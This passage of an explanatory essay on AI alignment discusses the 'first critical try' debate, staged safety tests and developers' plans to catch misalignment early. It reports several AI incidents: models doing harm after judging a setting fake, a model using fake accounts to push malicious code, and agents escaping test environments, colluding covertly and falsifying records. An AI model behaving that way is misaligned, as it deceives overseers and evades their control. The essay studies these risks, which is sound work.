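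But the newer models may also have learned how to behave specifically in staged scenarios. Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in the exercise, it had first stated that the setting was fake. The setting was indeed fake, so the exercise can't show what either model would do if it mistook a real system for a simulation. The table also doesn't show steady progress, because Opus 4.7 did severe harm less often than both newer models.

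In a separate test, the UK institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

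Replaying the real incidents gives better evidence, because the recorded computer outputs came from real systems. Anthropic put models in the original model's position just before a harmful step and let each take one turn. In the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 itself held back 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. In the research model's incident, Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% of the time, but Opus 5 almost never did. One turn in the middle of another model's work is a limited test, but the results for Mythos 5.1 are hard to explain by test recognition alone. In the two incidents where it was hard to tell whether the systems were real, Mythos 5.1 also said they were real more often than any other model when asked directly.

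Staged training therefore seems to teach models something that carries over to new situations, especially when the training is varied and gives reasons. How much carries over to the real world is less certain, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual if it suspects it is being examined, or worse if it thinks nobody can get hurt.

For a model that does harm only when it thinks its surroundings are simulated, the risk in real use is

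P(takes a real system for a simulation) × P(does harm, if it does so).

If a model mistakes a real task for a simulation 1 time in 1,000, and does harm in 3% of those cases, it does harm in about 30 of every million real tasks. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and did less severe harm when they did. But an ordinary simulation can't measure how often a model mistakes real tasks for simulations, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation there is right. Developers can estimate that rate from records of real use, or they can make harm less likely when the mistake happens by training models to respect limits even in obviously fake settings. This training matters most where the first mistake about a real system could be irreversible.

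## When the first failure cannot be undone

After the delivery robot breaks apart at the bottom of the stairs, it can't learn anything more, but its engineers can examine the wreck, put a rail across the landing and build another robot. So while the system learns from penalties, its developers learn from systems that failed. Saunders and colleagues corrected their Blocker after the Road Runner agent had died many times, and Anthropic looked for flaws in its training after its models had entered real organisations' systems.

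People can use what they learn from a failure only if they can try again. Some researchers fear an AI failure that would make this impossible, because AI systems would have killed everyone or permanently taken control. They call the first time this could happen the *first critical try*. Until then, developers have no example of the failure they most need to avoid, just as a robot that has never fallen has no example of a fall.

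### The argument in steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in a list of dangers in 2022. He expanded on it in a 2026 essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The argument concerns *alignment*, the task of making AI systems act as people intend even when they are able to do otherwise. It can be set out as follows:

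1. If AI keeps improving, some system will eventually be able to kill or permanently overpower everyone if it tries.
2. If it succeeds, nobody will be able to build a corrected version.
3. Before that point, developers can learn only from systems and situations in which such a failure is impossible.
4. A system that could overpower everyone differs from those earlier systems in ways that affect whether it is safe.
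5. Developers don't understand AI well enough to foresee all these differences.
6. A method that worked on every earlier system may therefore fail on the first dangerous one, with no chance to repair it.

Yudkowsky himself considers failure almost certain with anything like today's methods, for further reasons that he gives elsewhere.

Training faces the same obstacle as testing, because a developer can't let a lethal system act, see whether it kills its operators, and penalise it if it does. Training has to take place where failures are survivable, and the good behaviour then has to carry over to situations where they aren't. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that producing the dangerous problems early, in weaker systems, helps only to the extent that developers foresee the problems, manage to produce them in the laboratory, and find solutions that still work on the stronger system. He also argued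 that stopping at a safe level of capability isn't enough, because other developers would go further.

He compares the problem to choosing someone to manage a billion dollars. Lending the person ten dollars first is a poor test, because a thief would return the ten dollars and wait for the billion.

### Two space probes and a line of forts

The Viking 1 lander is one of Yudkowsky's historical examples of how preparation can fail. It had been working on Mars for six years when, in November 1982, engineers sent it new software to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. NASA had planned for errors after launch, but this one left the lander unable to receive corrections. Developers who rely on retraining an AI system or switching it off face a similar risk if the system can interfere with those controls.

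Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and could test parts in vacuum chambers, but no test on Earth could reproduce 11 months of leakage in zero gravity.

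The Maginot Line was a chain of forts that France began building in 1929 to stop a sudden German attack. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected an army to need at least three days to get through, which would give them time to move troops there. In 1940, German forces got through faster, and France fell before it could use what it had learned. France could lose many small battles without losing the country, but Yudkowsky warns against inferring from this that it could also recover from losing the war.

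These cases show that careful people can fail on a single attempt, but not how often they do. Yudkowsky chose all three because they were failures. Viking 1 had already landed successfully, and the German plan of 1940 also succeeded on its only attempt. NASA also survived the loss of Mars Observer and could apply what it learned to other probes.

AI developers can run a model millions of times before release, whereas NASA could fly Mars Observer only once. But NASA understood its valves and fuels far better than AI developers understand what happens inside their models, and a model, unlike a valve, may behave differently because it is being tested.

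### When a single try is safe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* separates several claims that people often combine. An action is a critical try if it relies on an assumption and would be disastrous if that assumption were false. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water assumes that it isn't poisoned. If it is, they won't learn from the mistake, but poisoning is so unlikely that nobody worries. Having only one try is therefore alarming only if failure is also reasonably likely.

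Carlsmith adds that developers can still learn from failures that fall short of ruin, for example by catching an AI system trying to take over. People have also succeeded at complicated things the first time, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real thing. The worry about AI is mainly that no safe conditions will be similar enough, and that claim needs a separate argument.

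He then asks whether a first critical try has to happen. AI systems have a *decisive strategic advantage* if they could kill or disempower all humans by trying to. The table lists his four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What would lead to disaster | Can people prevent the advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent tries to take over without help from other agents | Possibly, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single agent |
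| Coordination | Several agents agree to take over together | Harder, because people may need some agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power within a short period, without any agreement | Harder still, because preventing agreement isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a long period, without any agreement | Easier than in the short term, because people have time to correct each case |

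Suppose a company uses three AI agents to watch a fourth. The fourth can't take over alone, but all four together might. Carlsmith suggests denying such agents hidden ways to communicate, and relying more on people and on tools that aren't agents. Even agents that never communicate could act at the same time, for instance if a war made it easier for all of them to seize power.

The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 shows how hard it can be to keep agents apart. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. They used a software repository as a message board, so better security might have stopped them, but OpenAI hadn't expected them to use the repository that way.

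An advantage leads to disaster only if the agents use it. Carlsmith points out that people may not know when they have reached the first critical try, and that others may follow. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, who has helped run war games at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects several critical tries. If each had a one-in-three chance of failure, as in the commenter's illustration, the chance of surviving two independent tries would be (2/3)², or 44%. For a 90% chance of surviving five, the risk in each would have to be about 2%.

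The same commenter treats "first" and "critical" as things developers can change. A realistic rehearsal makes the real event less of a first, while monitoring and backup defences make it less critical because a failure no longer has to be final. The delivery robot's engineers could rehearse on a replica of the staircase or put a net across it.

### Learning something and learning enough

In 2022, Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list that Yudkowsky often blurred two claims: that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments before then. Christiano accepted that some failures would be final, but he expected developers to learn a great deal from experiments. Sam Marks, another researcher, objected that talk of a first critical try played down the value of earlier trial and error. He thought AI systems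 might start to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give developers a chance to respond.

The 2026 essay reopened this dispute. Its defenders said that Yudkowsky had never denied that people could learn *something* beforehand, and was asking whether they would learn *enough*. One of them compared the critics to someone who hears a painter ask whether this month's sales will cover the rent, and answers that selling paintings brings in money. Other commenters agreed that the question was how much people could learn, but said the essay gave no way to estimate it.

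Suppose an AI design has ten independent flaws, any of which would be fatal in a dangerous system. If work on weaker systems has a 90% chance of removing each flaw, the chance of removing all ten is only 35%. If the chance for each flaw is 99%, the chance of removing all ten is 90%. With just one flaw, a 90% chance of removing it gives a 90% chance of success. Someone who expects many separate ways to fail will therefore be much more pessimistic about the same experiments than someone who expects one or two.

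In the comments on the essay, Marks restated that he expects some risk of irrecoverable catastrophe at every level of AI ability, until people either suffer one or hand over to AI systems that can manage the risk from then on. He thinks people can reduce the risk substantially by using weaker systems to study alignment, strengthen the world's defences and do useful research. How much this helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. He and Yudkowsky agree that some failures would be final, but disagree about how much preparation can reduce the risk.

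### Catching misaligned systems early

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a way to learn from failures while they can still be undone. Developers train a model, then use several largely independent methods to look for signs of misalignment, such as examining its internal computations and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release and repeat the process if something goes wrong.

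The plan assumes that the loop will end after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model with no warning signs at that point is very likely to be aligned. It covers models with roughly the abilities of human experts. These models could then help with the harder task of aligning superhuman systems.

Using many methods makes sense because each is unreliable. If six independent methods each miss 30% of misaligned models, only about 1 in 1,400 of those models will get past all six. But if there is a 5% chance that a misaligned model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, at least 5% will get past however many methods are used.

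A long series of failed attempts in this loop is also a reason to distrust the model that finally passes. Suppose the tests catch 99% of misaligned models and pass every aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, about 1% of the models that pass are misaligned. But if only one attempt in 100 produces an aligned model, about half of those that pass are misaligned, and it takes about 50 attempts on average to get a model that passes.

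This calculation assumes the tests stay equally good. In practice, developers change the training in response to each warning, which may favour models that evade the tests. Anthropic considers it plausible that a full set of excellent tests could remain reliable through thousands of rounds of such changes, whereas two or three tests might become unreliable after a handful of rounds. It also expects the approach to weaken once AI is much better than people at reasoning about safety, because the AI might find ways around the tests that no person would think of.

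The evidence from 2026 on how early people can catch such problems is mixed. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that agents at OpenAI started to break out of their test environments in May, at least two months before the company disclosed the problem. Investigators could then study what the agents had done, and developers learned a lot from the failure. But the delay would have mattered far more if the agents could have prevented anyone from stopping them.

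Finding a problem also helps only if developers act on it. In several of the AI Futures Project's war games, the simulated AI systems warned that they couldn't reliably align their successors and asked for more time. The players acting as chief executives refused because they feared falling behind rivals. A war game is weak evidence of what real executives would do, but Anthropic's plan also depends on developers having enough time to start again despite competition.

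### Many small steps instead of one large one

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A reply from the same year, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, disputes the idea that good behaviour must survive one enormous change. It proposes that each generation of AI align a slightly more capable successor, so that nobody has to align a system far smarter than they are.

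The first generation of agents would only have to follow instructions on research tasks that take a human expert about a year, after training on similar tasks. It wouldn't have to be trustworthy with unlimited power, which most people wouldn't be either. Developers would ask it to build a system they could trust with two-year tasks, and so on. The weaker agents could check a more capable successor by combining their work, or by asking it questions only they could answer, such as asking it to forecast events that had already happened.

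Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this proposal in the book. They argue that an AI system able to solve alignment would have to be smarter than the best human researchers, and that people couldn't trust it until they had solved alignment. According to the reply, many copies of a model with one-year research skills might be enough. A critic in the comments objects that such a model would have to be aligned already. If developers can't tell good alignment research from bad, they can't train a model to produce the good kind.

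Small steps make each new system more familiar, but they also give errors more chances to enter and spread. If each of 20 generations has a 99% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, the chance that all 20 do is 82%. At 95% per generation, it falls to 36%. The chances might improve with each generation, since more capable systems may be better at checking their successors. The reply presents success as plausible rather than assured, and acknowledges that the arguments are compatible with a chance of AI takeover anywhere between 10% and 90%.

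### Changes of mind

Early in 2026, several researchers became more optimistic. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He argued that developers can learn from many failures, since progress is smooth and no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the first step of Yudkowsky's argument fails for any single new model, though it might still hold for many AI systems together.

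Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote a worried internal memo in 2025. In January 2026, he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he was more optimistic than ever, because simple changes to training had made models much better behaved. One of his examples was Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate, but Kutasov and colleagues later found that this improvement carried over less well to unfamiliar situations. Leike also warned that developers were still working "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what their models did.

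Others became more worried. *Have we already lost?* (2026) concludes that we have not, but its author had lost confidence in the safety plans of 2024. The Hugging Face attack in July changed more minds. Cotra, one of its independent investigators, had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately. Instead, she found large teams, with some agents willing to fail their own tasks to help the group. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover, and said it might be the last major warning.

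The economist Joshua Gans had argued that governments should wait for evidence of serious harm before slowing AI down. In *It's worse*, Gans (2026) wrote that this evidence had arrived. His case shows how a policy of learning from failure can work, as long as people survive the failure that changes their minds.

These researchers were partly responding to different evidence. The optimists relied mainly on tests in which newer models behaved better, while Cotra and Gans reacted to what agents did when they got past their limits. Both trends can be real. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) concludes that more capable models are also better aligned, but not by enough to offset the higher stakes. For example, if models misbehave half as often but each failure does ten times as much harm, the expected harm is five times as high.

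### How far the lessons carry over

The main disagreement is about how far lessons from systems that can't cause ruin apply to a system that can. More good results from today's models won't settle it, because both sides can expect them. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* acknowledges that models already sometimes become misaligned, but holds that the reasons to expect alignment to be *hard* have yet to appear. Suppose an optimist gives a method a 95% chance of working on the current generation of models, and a pessimist gives it 90%. If it works, someone who thought the two equally likely to be right should now put the probability that the optimist is right at about 51%. The rule of three doesn't help either, because it applies only while the system and its conditions stay the same.

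Tests across generations of models would be more informative. Developers could fix a training method and a set of monitors, predict how often the next and stronger model will misbehave, and then check the prediction without adjusting anything. They could also hide flaws in increasingly capable models and see whether tools developed on weaker ones still find them. The results would support Christiano and Marks if the predictions and tools kept working over large jumps in ability, and Yudkowsky if each generation needed new repairs for problems nobody foresaw.

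*OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) reports that expert assessments and tests of hacking skill had led the research group Epoch AI to expect that models could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But the agents' behavior and the reasons for it surprised Cotra. In this case, earlier systems were a better guide to the new agents' abilities than to their behavior, which is what alignment depends on.

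Marks expects dangerous habits to appear first in a clumsy form, and it would also help to know whether he is right. The agents' attempts to falsify their records fit his view. About 7% of the records that Cotra and her colleagues studied contained disguised commands, mostly in small and fairly obvious trials. However, the investigators couldn't rule out more skilful falsification, because it would have been harder to detect.

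All these tests become less useful if models can tell when people are watching. An OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) argues that future experiments will show almost nothing new about how models would behave without human control, because models will increasingly recognise staged opportunities and behave well in them. If so, developers may never again get evidence as trustworthy as what they already have. Methods that read a model's intentions from its internal computations could still provide some trustworthy evidence, but only if they don't depend on the model's cooperation. Researchers could check for that dependence by testing the methods on models trained to hide a known goal.

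Even good results would leave some doubt about the first system that could cause ruin. Suppose a safety method has carried over to a stronger generation five times in a row. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that it fails at the sixth step is 1 in 7. That estimate assumes that the sixth step is like the earlier ones, which Yudkowsky denies for the step to a system that could overpower everyone.
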